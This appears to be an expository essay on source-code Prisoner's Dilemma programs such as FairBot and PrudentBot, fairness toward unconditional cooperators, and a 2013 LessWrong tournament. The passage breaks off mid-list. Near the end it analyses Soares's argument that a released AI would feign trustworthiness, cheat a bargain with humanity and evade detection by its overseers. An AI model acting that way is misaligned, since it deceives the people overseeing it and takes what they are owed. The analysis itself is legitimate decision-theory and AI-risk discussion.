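Two PrudentBots can use different systems. Patrick LaVictoire, who announced the preprint by Barasz and colleagues in 2013, explained that to cooperate, each must check the other's treatment of DefectBot in a system strong enough to prove the consistency of the system in which the other looks for cooperation. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 therefore fails to cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, because PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency. LaVictoire said he would probably submit a version that looks for cooperation in PA and checks the opponent's treatment of DefectBot in a much stronger system,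 such as PA+100. This version would cooperate with more kinds of PrudentBot and would still be unexploitable.

The following table gives the points for each pairing, with the program on the left first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| DefectBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
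| PrudentBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Danielson's players get these scores if they never make mistakes. But his reciprocal cooperators needed a default rule to cooperate with each other, because neither could safely commit first. PrudentBots don't need one, because Löb's theorem lets each prove that the other will cooperate with it. Each also checks that the other defects against DefectBot, which rules out unconditional cooperators.

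### Why prudence needs a third party

PrudentBot checks how its opponent acts against DefectBot, even though DefectBot isn't playing. Barasz and colleagues proved that, at least among what they call modal agents, no simpler program that checks only how the opponent acts against the program itself can do what PrudentBot does.

A modal agent's move depends only on which statements about its opponent have proofs. These statements can be about how the opponent treats the agent itself or certain simpler modal agents that the programmer chose in advance. All four programs in the table are modal agents. CliqueBot isn't, because it treats two programs differently if their code differs, even if they always behave the same way.

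Their Theorem 4.10 is about modal agents that consider no third parties. If there is a proof that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. The proof, for an agent X, is short:

1. X's move depends only on what can be proved about one statement, "the opponent cooperates with X".
2. If the opponent is CooperateBot, this statement has a proof, because CooperateBot cooperates with everyone.
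3. If the opponent is FairBot, the statement is true exactly when there is a proof that X cooperates with FairBot. That is how FairBot works.
4. We have assumed that there is such a proof. Checking it gives us a proof that FairBot cooperates with X.
5. The statement therefore has a proof whichever of the two X is playing. Since X takes nothing else into account, it makes the same move against both. It cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot.

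FairBot's cooperation depends on X's, but once X is certain to cooperate, FairBot is too, so X can't distinguish it from CooperateBot by how it treats X. The two bots differ only in how they treat a player that defects, and X isn't going to defect. PrudentBot tells them apart by checking how they treat DefectBot, which it uses as a stand-in for itself.

The stand-in isn't perfect. Suppose a programmer changes CooperateBot to defect if the opponent's code is exactly DefectBot's. The new program still cooperates with every other defector, including a copy of DefectBot with an extra space. It passes PrudentBot's test, so PrudentBot cooperates with it and gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get by defecting.

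PrudentBot can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose FairBot had an exception that made it cooperate with DefectBot. This modified program would cooperate with PrudentBot if PrudentBot cooperated with it. But PrudentBot defects because the program cooperates with DefectBot, so they get 1 each instead of 2. PrudentBot therefore follows the prudent rule only against opponents that treat DefectBot as they would treat PrudentBot if it defected.

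### Is PrudentBot the best program to submit?

No program is best against every possible opponent, but one might be best against a limited range of them. Canning's *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (1992) showed that two agents who know each other's algorithms can act rationally if we consider only certain games and opponents with rational algorithms. But restricting the opponents this way would presumably exclude unconditional cooperators. Barasz and colleagues asked instead whether PrudentBot might be the best modal agent, and found several obstacles to proving it.

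Some modal agents reward behaviour that PrudentBot avoids. One of them, TrollBot, cooperates with you only if there is a proof that you cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets a payoff of 2 against TrollBot, whereas FairBot and PrudentBot get 1. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Therefore, no modal agent can do at least as well as every other modal agent against all opponents.

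A reader of the announcement by Barasz and colleagues described a less contrived family of opponents. The first is CooperateBot, and each later member, a copycat, does to you what you would do to the member before it. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so the first copycat cooperates with FairBot, FairBot cooperates in return, and they get 2 each. The same happens with every later copycat. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the first copycat defects against PrudentBot, and PrudentBot gets only 1 from it and from every later copycat.

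Compared with FairBot, PrudentBot gains a point against each CooperateBot and loses one against each copycat, so it does better overall only if it meets more CooperateBots than copycats. LaVictoire was content for PrudentBot to defect against all copycats because he expected CooperateBots to be more common.

JustBot, another modal agent, cooperates with you if there is a proof that you cooperate with FairBot. It treats everyone exactly as FairBot does, but how it treats you doesn't depend on how you treat it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot would cooperate with PrudentBot even if PrudentBot defected against JustBot alone. A prudent player would defect against JustBot and get 3 points, but PrudentBot cooperates and gets only 2, because modal agents can't distinguish between programs that always behave in the same way. A program that cooperates with FairBot's exact code and defects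 against everything else would get 3 points from JustBot.

Other opponents, such as WaitFairBot, are willing to cooperate but hard to predict. WaitFairBot has numbered versions, and version K cooperates only if PA+K is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates. If PA+K is consistent, the consistency condition never stops WaitFairBot from cooperating. But you can't prove in PA+K, or in any weaker system, that WaitFairBot will cooperate, because you would first have to prove that PA+K is consistent.

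PrudentBot searches for a proof in PA that WaitFairBot will cooperate with it and doesn't find one, so it defects. WaitFairBot then defects too, and they get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if PrudentBot had cooperated. FairBot fails in the same way, while CooperateBot gets 2. Searching in a stronger system can help, but according to Barasz and colleagues, every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to establish cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

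PrudentBot could avoid this loss by cooperating whenever it can't predict what an opponent will do, but that would give people a reason to write unpredictable programs that exploit it. LaVictoire pointed out that for any modal agent, there are also programs that are just as hard to predict and that defect.

Barasz and colleagues left open whether any modal agent is the best in a useful sense. They also suggested looking beyond modal agents, for example at a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates and is unexploitable. If such a program worked, it would defect against CooperateBot without needing a specific test involving DefectBot. They considered PrudentBot "good enough" for the modal agents one might expect to meet, since they didn't think that programs like TrollBot or JustBot would arise naturally. They did expect to meet CooperateBots, though mostly as natural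 processes that don't respond to what anyone does, and this is a large part of why they preferred PrudentBot to FairBot.

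## The charge of anthropomorphism and the replies to it

Barasz and colleagues expected some readers to prefer FairBot to PrudentBot because cooperating with a program that would never defect seems decent. They ask whether this cooperation might be "a feature, not a bug", but they think it is a bug. In a footnote they call defecting the "obviously correct response" to CooperateBot, and they suspect that people who disagree are anthropomorphizing, or attributing human qualities to a program.

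### The cold virus and the rock

Suppose you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out. You would rather stay at home and infect nobody. The virus has a "choice" too, since it could mutate and make you ill enough to go to hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak. You know that cold viruses almost never do this. According to Barasz and colleagues, writing down the payoffs shows that you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus. With Philipps's scores, the payoffs are as follows.

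| | The virus stays mild | The virus turns severe |
|---|---|---|
| You go out | You get 2, the virus gets 2 | You get 0, the virus gets 3 |
| You stay at home | You get 3, the virus gets 0 | You get 1, the virus gets 1 |

Going out counts as cooperating, because it lets the virus spread. The virus cooperates by staying mild, and since it does so whatever you do, it is an unconditional cooperator. Under the fair rule, you should therefore go out and infect your friends to repay the virus for not making you sicker. Barasz and colleagues admit that the example is facetious, but they think it has a serious point, since most of us look after our own lives without worrying whether cold viruses flourish.

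When LaVictoire announced the preprint, he wrote that you don't want your program to make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it. Any natural phenomenon that doesn't predict your actions can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot.

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Things of every size, from viruses to governments, show signs of pursuing goals, and nothing labels some of them as players and the rest as scenery.
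2. Given a suitable game, you could describe almost any of them as an unconditional cooperator.
3. In many of these games, as with the virus, we would defect without qualms.
4. The fair rule tells us to cooperate in all of them.
5. So the fair rule is wrong about many unconditional cooperators.
6. People who feel that CooperateBot deserves better are probably picturing a person, which would explain the feeling without justifying it.

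The cold virus and the rock are weaker examples than they seem. In another footnote, Barasz and colleagues explain that colds stay mild because, throughout history and in most of the world today, a virus that made its host sicker would have had fewer chances to spread. If so, the virus gives up nothing by staying mild, and its scores in the right-hand column are too high for the game to be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The rock is an even worse example, because it gains nothing from any concession and so has no scores at all. A defender of the fair rule could reply that we owe fairness only to players, and that neither the virus nor the rock is one.

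But FairBot can't make that distinction, because it ignores what its opponent stands to gain or lose. Its user must therefore decide beforehand what counts as an opponent, which is not easy, according to step 1. PrudentBot does some of this sorting itself, since neither a rock nor a cold virus would defect against DefectBot.

### Two exceptions

Barasz and colleagues allow two cases in which you might treat a virus differently. In one, the virus is intelligent enough to predict what its host will do and mutate accordingly. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability *p* whether you will go out, and stays mild only if it predicts that you will. Going out is then better for you if *p* is above three quarters, the same threshold as in Lewis's case of two players who think alike. A prudent player would go out too, because this virus's cooperation depends on hers, so the exception doesn't favour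 the fair rule.

The other exception is that you might care about viruses roughly as much as you care about your healthy friends, and then the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. LaVictoire makes the same exception for anything whose welfare you care about but that can't base its actions on yours. A kind person who cooperates with everybody fits this description.

So whether the other player's choice depends on yours is independent of whether anyone on the other side has interests at stake.

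| | Nobody's interests are at stake | Somebody's interests are at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The choice doesn't depend on yours | A rock or a cold virus | A kind person who cooperates with everyone |
| The choice depends on yours | A FairBot whose score goes to nobody | A neighbour who returns like for like |

PrudentBot distinguishes between opponents by row, but sympathy for an opponent should depend on the column. The virus and rock examples both come from the top-left cell, while the argument about fairness is mostly about the top-right cell. Barasz and colleagues say that both exceptions apply far more to human beings than to viruses, and that their theorems have no direct implications for how people should treat each other.

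### A dilemma without sympathy

Five years before the FairBot preprint, Yudkowsky (2008) complained in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* that the usual story about prisoners is not a true example of the dilemma. It asks readers to pretend that they are completely selfish, and he thinks they can't, just as jurors can't forget what they know when a judge tells them to. Most people care at least a little if a confederate spends three years in prison. They may prefer mutual cooperation to going free at his expense, and if they do, they aren't in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

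Yudkowsky therefore invented an opponent nobody would feel for. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that humanity can produce only by working with a machine from another dimension. The machine cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe, and it wants the substance to make more of them. Each side has one chance to seize more than its share, but seizing destroys some of the substance. If neither side seizes extra, two billion people live and the machine gets two paperclips. If only humanity does, three billion live and the machine gets none. If only the machine does, it gets three paperclips and nobody lives. If both do, a billion people live and the machine gets one paperclip. These are Philipps's scores, with human lives in billions. The machine feels no pleasure or pain and wouldn't feel betrayed.

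Now suppose we know the machine will cooperate whatever we do. If the fair rule applies to every player, we must cooperate too, and a billion people die so that another universe can have two more paperclips. That is a terrible result, and I doubt many defenders of the rule would accept it. The example is harder to dismiss than the virus, because the machine has a goal, gives something up by cooperating, and does worse if we defect.

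Yudkowsky's own machine was not an unconditional cooperator, though, and when readers assumed he thought humanity should defect against it, he replied, "I didn't say I would defect." Both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so if the machine's choice depends closely enough on ours, we save more lives by cooperating. We can have this reason to cooperate even if we don't care about the other player. We don't have it with an unconditional cooperator, whose choice doesn't depend on ours, so any reason to cooperate has to come from concern for the other player or from something we owe them.

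The economist Robin Hanson commented that the payoffs in a game are supposed to reflect everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other player, and that students keep missing this however often teachers repeat it. Another reader calculated what this implies for the standard table that Yudkowsky used, in which a player who exploits a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If each player cares twice as much about himself as about the other, those payoffs would have to represent a gain of 10 for the exploiter and a loss of 5 for the cooperator. If they care about each other as much as about themselves, no gains and losses could produce the table, because they would always agree on which outcome was better. Friends can therefore face a real Prisoner's Dilemma, but only when one of them could gain a great deal at the other's expense.

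### How much do the other player's points count?

With Philipps's scores, cooperating with an unconditional cooperator is better if *w*, the weight you give each of the other player's points, is above one half. In the paperclip example, cooperating is better only if you think a paperclip in another universe is worth more than half a billion lives.

Cooperating is worthwhile when *w* is greater than *c*/*g*, where *c* is what you give up and *g* is what the other player gains. For the caps this threshold is one half, because Rose gives up 1 and Bill gains 2. Holding a door open might take you one second and save someone with a heavy box ten, so you should do it if you care more than a tenth as much about their time as about your own.

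You may not know whether the other player is somebody or just a mechanism. Let *q* be the probability that it is someone whose points count as much as yours, and suppose that otherwise its points count for nothing. Cooperating is then worth 2 + 2*q* on average and defecting is worth 3, so cooperating is better if *q* is above one half. If you give a real person's points a weight of only *w*, then *q* times *w* must be above one half. At a weight of 0.8, you would need to be more than 62.5% sure that the other player was a person. At a weight of one half or less, even certainty wouldn't be enough.

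It can be worth finding out whether you face a person or a mechanism before you choose. If *q* is one half, cooperating and defecting are both worth 3. If you knew which you faced, you would cooperate with the person, which is worth 4, and defect against the mechanism, which is worth 3. That averages 3.5, so the information is worth up to half a point, and less when you are already fairly sure either way.

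These calculations are about kindness, but anyone kind enough to cooperate with Bill would also cooperate with a defector, which the fair rule doesn't require. Fairness is better represented by supposing that the only wrong is exploiting a person who cooperates. Suppose you would give up *k* points to avoid doing that. Defecting against a cooperator that may be a person is then worth 3 − *qk*, and cooperating is worth 2, so you should cooperate if *qk* is greater than 1. If you would give up 2 points, *q* must be above one half, as before. If you would give up 10, a probability of just over 10% is enough. You have no reason to cooperate with defectors in either case. Barasz and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. They make an exception for people who care about the other player's welfare, but you can think that exploiting a stranger is wrong without caring much about him.

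Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, argues that writers on AI risk sometimes go too far in removing sympathy for Clippy, the paperclip machine. He agrees that Yudkowsky breaks this sympathy on purpose, but thinks that being nice includes giving other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. He asks us to imagine kind, law-abiding people who spend all their spare money on making paperclips. We may find this a waste, but we would normally leave them to it, as we do with stamp collectors.

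Carlsmith's niceness includes helping other agents when we lose little by it, but it does not require us to adopt their preferences as our own. A small *w* is enough for that kind of help. With a weight of 0.1, you would hold the door for anyone who gained more than ten times what you lost, but you would still keep both caps. So his objection supports giving unconditional cooperators some protection from pointless harm, but it doesn't justify the fair rule when the stakes are as even as in the caps example.

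### Trust that rests on a belief, and people behind the mechanism

The virus is a good counterexample to the claim that we must repay every benefit. Anyone who defends FairBot because cooperation always deserves cooperation has to accept that we owe something to cold viruses, or say which cooperators deserve cooperation. But the explanation in step 6 doesn't apply to a human cooperator like Bill, because Rose isn't making a mistake if she pictures a person when she thinks about him.

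Many people we would call too trusting cooperate only conditionally. Suppose a shopkeeper lets you take goods and pay next week because you look honest. She would refuse if she thought you meant to cheat, so her choice depends on what she believes about you. It depends on your real intentions only as far as she can detect them. Let *d* be the probability that she recognises a customer who doesn't intend to pay. If she always trusts honest customers, the earlier condition *a* − *b* > ½ becomes *d* > ½, so paying is in your interest if she spots more than half of the cheats. If she spots only one in five, cheating earns you an average of 2.6 and paying earns you 2.

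In that case, following the prudent rule means cheating her. But she has a mind and a reason for trusting you, so sympathising with her isn't anthropomorphising. She would even pass PrudentBot's test, because she turns away customers who obviously won't pay, just as FairBot defects against DefectBot. To justify cheating her, you would need an argument that has nothing to do with viruses.

People's interests may also be at stake even when you are dealing with a mechanism. Suppose a farmer leaves eggs in a box by the road, with a tin for the money. Anyone can take the eggs, whether or not they pay, so the box "cooperates" unconditionally. If you feel that you should pay, it is because you are thinking of the farmer, not because you imagine that the box has feelings.

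The same is true of the source-code game as LaVictoire introduced it, since each programmer receives whatever their program wins. If someone submits CooperateBot, PrudentBot leaves that person with nothing. You might feel sorry for them without mistaking the program for a person. LaVictoire would presumably reply that most of the CooperateBots he had in mind are natural processes, which have no programmer. That is a good reason to ignore a rock, but it means *q* should be the probability that anybody loses when you defect, not the probability that the cooperator itself is a person.

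### When do people see a mind?

Step 6 is a claim about psychology, and research on anthropomorphism gives it only partial support. *On seeing human* (2007) proposes that when people anthropomorphize depends on how readily they think of human beings and apply what they know about them, how much they want to understand and predict something's behaviour, and how much they want company.

The vocabulary of the Prisoner's Dilemma probably does bring human beings to mind, since it is hard to read that a program cooperates, trusts or is exploited without thinking of a person. On the other hand, *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) found that people anthropomorphized nonhuman agents more when the agents seemed unpredictable, and took this as evidence that people do it partly to feel in control of their surroundings. That motive probably applies less to CooperateBot,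 which is as predictable as an opponent can be because it always makes the same move.

People may also be less inclined to attribute generous behavior to a person. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009) found that participants more often believed their partner was a human and not a computer when the offer was unusually bad than when it was unusually good, even when the human partners had no money at stake. In further experiments, participants gambled and were more likely to think somebody had influenced the result when they lost. This evidence suggests that we would be more tempted to see a person in DefectBot than in CooperateBot.

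But participants in the ultimatum game had to guess what their partner was, whereas readers of Barasz and colleagues know that CooperateBot is a trivial program. They can still feel sorry for it, as people sometimes do for a broken toy. Kindness might encourage this feeling in a different way, since *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) cites evidence that people attribute more of a mind to those they like. But this is only a correlation, and people may like others because they see a mind in them.

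Attributing goals to a thing isn't always a mistake. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* describes how people who treat a machine as having goals and intentions expect it to behave rationally and consistently, which helps them make sense of what it does. Barasz and colleagues do something similar when they give the virus a choice and a set of payoffs. But it would be a mistake to go from "it behaves as if it wanted to spread" to "I owe it something".

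### Taking a person for a mechanism

People also make the opposite mistake. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) uses the term "mechanistic dehumanization" for likening people to objects or automata and denying that they have warmth, emotions or individuality. It lists rigidity, passivity and regularity among the traits typical of machines. An unconditional cooperator shows all three, since he makes the same move every time and never retaliates. Predictable people may seem less human if unpredictability makes machines seem more so, but Waytz and colleagues tested this effect only on nonhuman agents.

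The prudent rule might encourage this way of seeing people. According to *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, we have to infer what others think and feel to perceive them as human. Rose needs to think about what Bill is like until she knows that he will cooperate whatever she does. After that, his reasons make no difference to her score, and she can stop thinking about them. With a player who might retaliate, she would have to keep thinking about what he wanted.

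People can be indifferent to the aims of other humans, as well as to those of a machine from another dimension. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* also cites evidence that people attribute mental states more readily to members of their own group than to outsiders. One reader of *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that the Spanish conquest of Mesoamerica was a real example of the dilemma. Some inhabitants reportedly asked whether the Spanish ate gold, because they couldn't see why else anyone would kill for it.

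When we have only text to go on, we can now mistake a program for a person and a person for a program at the same time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a computer program simultaneously, then judged which was the person. When the language model GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. Suppose that both partners had been unconditional cooperators and that participants had cooperated only with the one they thought was human. They would have cooperated with the program and exploited the person 73% of the time.

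Judges did a little better in a Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), but it had only 36 games. Their final judgements were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make the model easier to spot. Neither experiment involved a Prisoner's Dilemma, and how people treat machines they know to be machines is a separate question. But in a short conversation with a stranger, a player may have no good way to tell whether *q* is closer to 0 or to 1.

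With Philipps's scores, the two mistakes do equal damage if we count everyone's points alike. If you take a mechanism for a person, you get 2 when you could have had 3, and nobody benefits. If you take a person for a mechanism, you get 3 instead of 2, but she gets 0 instead of 2. The total loss is 1 point in both cases, which is why the threshold for *q* was one half. But the first mistake lowers your own score, while the second lowers hers. It therefore seems reasonable to want better than even odds that the other player is a mechanism before you exploit it.

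This caution needs a limit, or we would again be making concessions to rocks. Carlsmith faces a similar problem because he doubts that we understand consciousness well enough to exclude everything that lacks it, and he would rather include too much than too little. He admits that he has to explain why babies count and apples don't. He tentatively suggests looking at how sophisticated something's thinking is, how much it acts as an agent, and whether it would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances. A cold virus does badly on all three, but Bill does well, since he could have bargained with Rose over the caps if he had been less generous.

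## Checking costs and onlookers: when exploiting a blind cooperator stops paying, 2013 to 2022

PrudentBot earns an extra point from every CooperateBot it meets, but it may lose more than that against other programs, which can read how it would treat CooperateBot and refuse to cooperate with it for that reason. PrudentBot also has to prove more about its opponents than FairBot does, and its scores so far don't account for the extra computation.

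### The LessWrong tournament of 2013

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a source-code tournament for readers of LessWrong. Entrants wrote programs in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each program played one round against every other entry, received the opponent's code as its input, and had ten seconds to choose. The payoffs were the same as Philipps's. A program that crashed or ran out of time received the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent received the payoff for facing a defector, so nobody could gain by failing to answer. One reader offered the winner half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

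Mennen announced the results of a tournament with 21 entries in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013). Margaret Sy's program won with 39 points, and the next two had 38 and 36. All three ignored the other player's code and chose at random, though Sy's was biased towards defecting.

Random players did well partly because many of the more ambitious programs ran their opponent's code to predict its move. A random player might cooperate in the test and then defect in the game. Luck also mattered, since each pair played only once. A reader who reran the tournament 100 times found that Sy's program came third on average, and the other two random players came sixth and seventh.

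| Entry | What it did | Official score | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBots, defected against everyone else | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Defected against everyone in the official run | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Chose at random, usually defecting | 39 | 35.0 |
| Three CooperateBots | Cooperated with everyone | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 each |

Before the deadline, Nate Soares, who entered as So8res, doubted that anyone would be mad enough to submit a CooperateBot, but three people did. Another entrant, whose program cooperated with CooperateBot in the hope of tricking some other programs, complained that "trolls" had submitted the CooperateBots, though he later changed the word to "players".

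He complained that people who submit CooperateBot aren't trying to win. Several readers thought this a poor excuse. They said that people often play games for reasons other than winning, and that an entrant who predicts his opponents wrongly has only himself to blame. One added that an experimental tournament is more useful if it shows how well simple strategies do.

Two of the three had thought about their chances. One had noticed that people in the discussion talked much more about securing mutual cooperation than about exploiting anyone, and he guessed that the clever programs would cooperate with CooperateBot but fail to cooperate with each other. Someone asked him whether he had really expected the designers of exploitative programs to discuss them in public. The other, who didn't know much Scheme, had simulated the tournament in advance using the strategies people had mentioned, and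 CooperateBot had done fairly well.

They were partly right. A CooperateBot gets 2 points from each opponent that cooperates and nothing from the others, so an average of 26.1 means about 13 of its 20 opponents cooperated. But the rest defected and got 3 points each, and the three CooperateBots came 16th, 17th and 18th.

### Which program is the just one?

Some entrants had a selfish reason to cooperate with CooperateBot. A user called wubbles announced in advance that he had submitted a program that cooperated only with programs that would cooperate with CooperateBot. Mennen's rules included a very similar program as an example of a correct entry.

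Yudkowsky replied to wubbles that surely it was common sense to defect against CooperateBot, to punish it for cooperating with DefectBot. Another user thought that wubbles's program, which checks how you treat CooperateBot, was JustBot, from the paper by Barasz and colleagues. Yudkowsky, who called JustBot "JusticeBot", pointed out that it cooperates with those who cooperate with FairBot, and the user agreed. But Soares and others in the same discussion used "JusticeBot" for a program that, like wubbles's, checks how you treat CooperateBot.

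JustBot cooperates with PrudentBot, but wubbles's program defects because PrudentBot would exploit CooperateBot. Exploiting CooperateBot therefore doesn't lower your score against JustBot. It lowers your score only against players who defect against anyone who would exploit an unconditional cooperator. We can call these players judges.

### How many judges does it take?

Let *r* be the share of unconditional cooperators among your opponents, and *j* the share of judges. Suppose judges cooperate with you only if you cooperate with them and you would also spare an unconditional cooperator, and that nobody else cares how you treat unconditional cooperators. If you exploit unconditional cooperators, you get 3 from each of them and 1 from each judge. If you spare them, you get 2 from each member of either group. Exploiting earns 3*r* + *j* and sparing earns 2*r* + 2*j*, so exploiting earns more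 when *r* is greater than *j*.

For other payoffs, let *T*, *R* and *P* again stand for what you get from exploitation, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. You gain *T* − *R* from each unconditional cooperator you exploit and lose *R* − *P* with each judge, so exploiting pays when

*r*(*T* − *R*) > *j*(*R* − *P*).

The more people gain from cooperating with each other, the fewer judges it takes to protect an unconditional cooperator. If *T* is 10, *R* is 9 and *P* is 1, an exploiter gains 1 point from each unconditional cooperator and loses 8 with each judge. One judge for every eight unconditional cooperators then cancels the gain.

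BabyBear is a program that cooperates with everyone. MamaBear is a program that cooperates with you only if you cooperate with it and would cooperate with BabyBear. With Philipps's scores, a player who meets one of each gets 4 either way: 3 + 1 by exploiting BabyBear, or 2 + 2 by cooperating with both. With two BabyBears and one MamaBear, exploiting the BabyBears earns 7 and cooperating with everyone earns 6. With one BabyBear and two MamaBears, exploiting BabyBear earns 5 and cooperating with everyone earns 6. BabyBear behaves the same way in all three cases, so whether exploiting it pays depends on how many MamaBears there are for each BabyBear.

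Judges must also find out what you did, or would do. In a source-code game, they can read it in your program. If they can find out only one time in four, it takes four times as many judges to deter exploitation. Players who took Yudkowsky's reply to wubbles literally would have the opposite effect. They would cooperate only with those who defect against CooperateBot, giving an exploiter 2 points and a kinder player 1, so each would cancel out one judge.

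### Exploiting the judges

Soares told the entrants that exploiting CooperateBot was common sense, but that they should pass up the extra point if they expected to meet more JusticeBots than CooperateBots. His reason was that they could then exploit the JusticeBots rather than cooperate with them.

You can exploit JusticeBots of this kind because their move depends only on how you treat CooperateBot. If you spare CooperateBot and defect against JusticeBot, you get 2 from CooperateBot and 3 from JusticeBot, for a total of 2*r* + 3*j*. If you exploit CooperateBot and JusticeBot punishes you, the total is 3*r* + *j*. Exploiting CooperateBot now scores higher only when *r* is greater than 2*j*, so half as many JusticeBots as before are enough to make you spare it.

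Quinn's program, which did best in the reruns, cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against all other opponents. The closest comparison is selbram's program, which defected in the official run. If it also defected in every rerun, the two programs' averages imply that about five opponents other than the CooperateBots cooperated with selbram's program and about seven with Quinn's. Quinn's program gave up 3 points by cooperating with the CooperateBots and gained about 4 from the two additional cooperators.

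We can't be sure that those two were judges. But in the discussion of *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, another entrant mentioned exploiting several programs that used simple tests like the one in Mennen's example, and said he hadn't expected so many. If there were about two judges and three CooperateBots, a player who meant to cooperate with the judges would have done better by exploiting the CooperateBots, while one who meant to exploit the judges would have done better by cooperating with the CooperateBots, as Quinn did.

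One entrant first wrote something like PrudentBot, which cooperated only with programs that defected against DefectBot. He removed that condition because he was afraid of the judges. When he learned that three people had submitted CooperateBots, he thought removing it had probably been a mistake. His scores can't show whether he was right, because a bug made his program crash whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other programs.

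Another reader called it "utterly insane" to cooperate with CooperateBot in a single-round tournament, but suggested that this might make sense in one with many rounds. If unconditional cooperators die out quickly, you lose little by cooperating with them, and you can use your treatment of them as a signal to everybody else. But he added that opponents who know how little you lose by sending this signal should test you on harder cases.

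### Soares's rock

In 2022 Soares, by then the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, returned to the question with the example of a rock that has the word "cooperate" written on it. He favours a decision theory on which you should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, because whether it contains the million depends on what you would do. He disagrees with the conclusion people sometimes draw that anyone who follows this theory is friendly and cooperative. He argues that if someone had filled the box without trying to predict you, you should take both boxes. You should also defect against the rock, if there is nothing else to consider, because its move doesn't depend on what you would do.

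He allows an exception. Suppose 10% of the players you might meet are such rocks and 90% are judges who cooperate if and only if you cooperate with them and would cooperate with the rock. With Philipps's scores, exploiting rocks averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, while cooperating with both rocks and judges earns 2. If there are only these two types of player, exploiting rocks earns more only when rocks are more than half the population. Quinn's trick doesn't work here, because these judges also require you to cooperate with them.

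The disagreement between Lewis and his opponents made no difference when the unconditional cooperator was alone, but it matters once there are judges. Suppose you are facing an unconditional cooperator, and the judges have already predicted what you will do. Lewis would still defect, because nothing he does now can change their predictions. Soares would cooperate, because the judges cooperate only with people who would cooperate with the unconditional cooperator in this situation. If the judges instead watch what you do and respond later, even Lewis has a reason to cooperate.

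Soares doesn't think the world contains many judges. He sees nothing especially virtuous in cooperating with a rock, and he thinks a rock that wants better treatment should stop being a rock instead of hoping that somebody will punish its exploiters. He also thinks we should weight players by how much they have to offer. A few wealthy judges could protect many poor rocks, but it would take an enormous number of poor judges to protect one wealthy rock.

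Soares's wealthy rock stands for humanity. Some people hope that a powerful AI that cared only about paperclips would still leave us a few stars, because agents who reason as Soares recommends cooperate with each other. He argues that they cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want. If people release the AI without being able to tell whether it will share anything, their decision doesn't depend on whether it will, so it has no reason to share.

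We can put this in the same terms as the shopkeeper who lets honest-looking customers pay later. Suppose people would certainly release an AI that was going to leave them a share *s* of the reachable universe. If it wasn't, they would catch it and keep it locked up with probability *d*. An AI that keeps the bargain gets 1 − *s*, and one that plans to cheat gets 1 − *d* on average. An AI should keep the bargain only if *d* is greater than *s*, so to get half the universe, people would have to catch more than half of the cheats. Soares thinks they would catch far fewer, because an AI has even more reason to look trustworthy than to be trustworthy.

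If people asked for a very small share, such as a single star system, *s* would be tiny, and even a slight chance of catching a cheat should be enough. Soares replies that a very intelligent AI could study the people who released it and become almost certain that they hadn't looked in the right place. He guesses that it would need evidence equivalent to about 75 coin tosses, or odds of roughly 1 in 40 billion trillion. He adds that anyone who understood an AI well enough to enforce the bargain could probably build one that treated people well without a bargain.

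Judges elsewhere in the universe could protect us only if they refused to trade with the AI because of what it had done to us, and if their trade was worth more to it than everything it took. Soares doubts that such judges are common enough or rich enough, though nobody has evidence either way. His argument also covers only what an AI that doesn't care about people would gain. Cooperating with a stone is no virtue, but that tells us little about how anyone should treat humanity, which, unlike a stone, has interests.

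### When every check costs something

One LessWrong commenter defended the judge's rule partly because it requires predicting only how the opponent would treat CooperateBot. His critic replied that the commenter would defect against agents who follow Soares's kind of decision theory, since they exploit CooperateBot. The critic also cared only whether a program eventually finishes, not how long it takes. But if thinking uses up resources, players may prefer a rule that needs less of it.

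In 2018 Scott Garrabrant, a colleague of Soares, analyzed a version of the game in which reasoning reduces a program's payoff. CooperateBot and DefectBot don't look at their opponents, so their payoffs aren't reduced. FairBot's payoff drops by *e* for one level of reasoning about what it can prove. PrudentBot's drops by 2*e* because checking how the opponent treats DefectBot requires a second level. The other payoffs are Philipps's.

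Even a small cost upsets the cooperation between two FairBots:

1. If everyone else is a FairBot, you do best as CooperateBot. FairBots cooperate with you just the same, and you get 2 instead of 2 − *e*.
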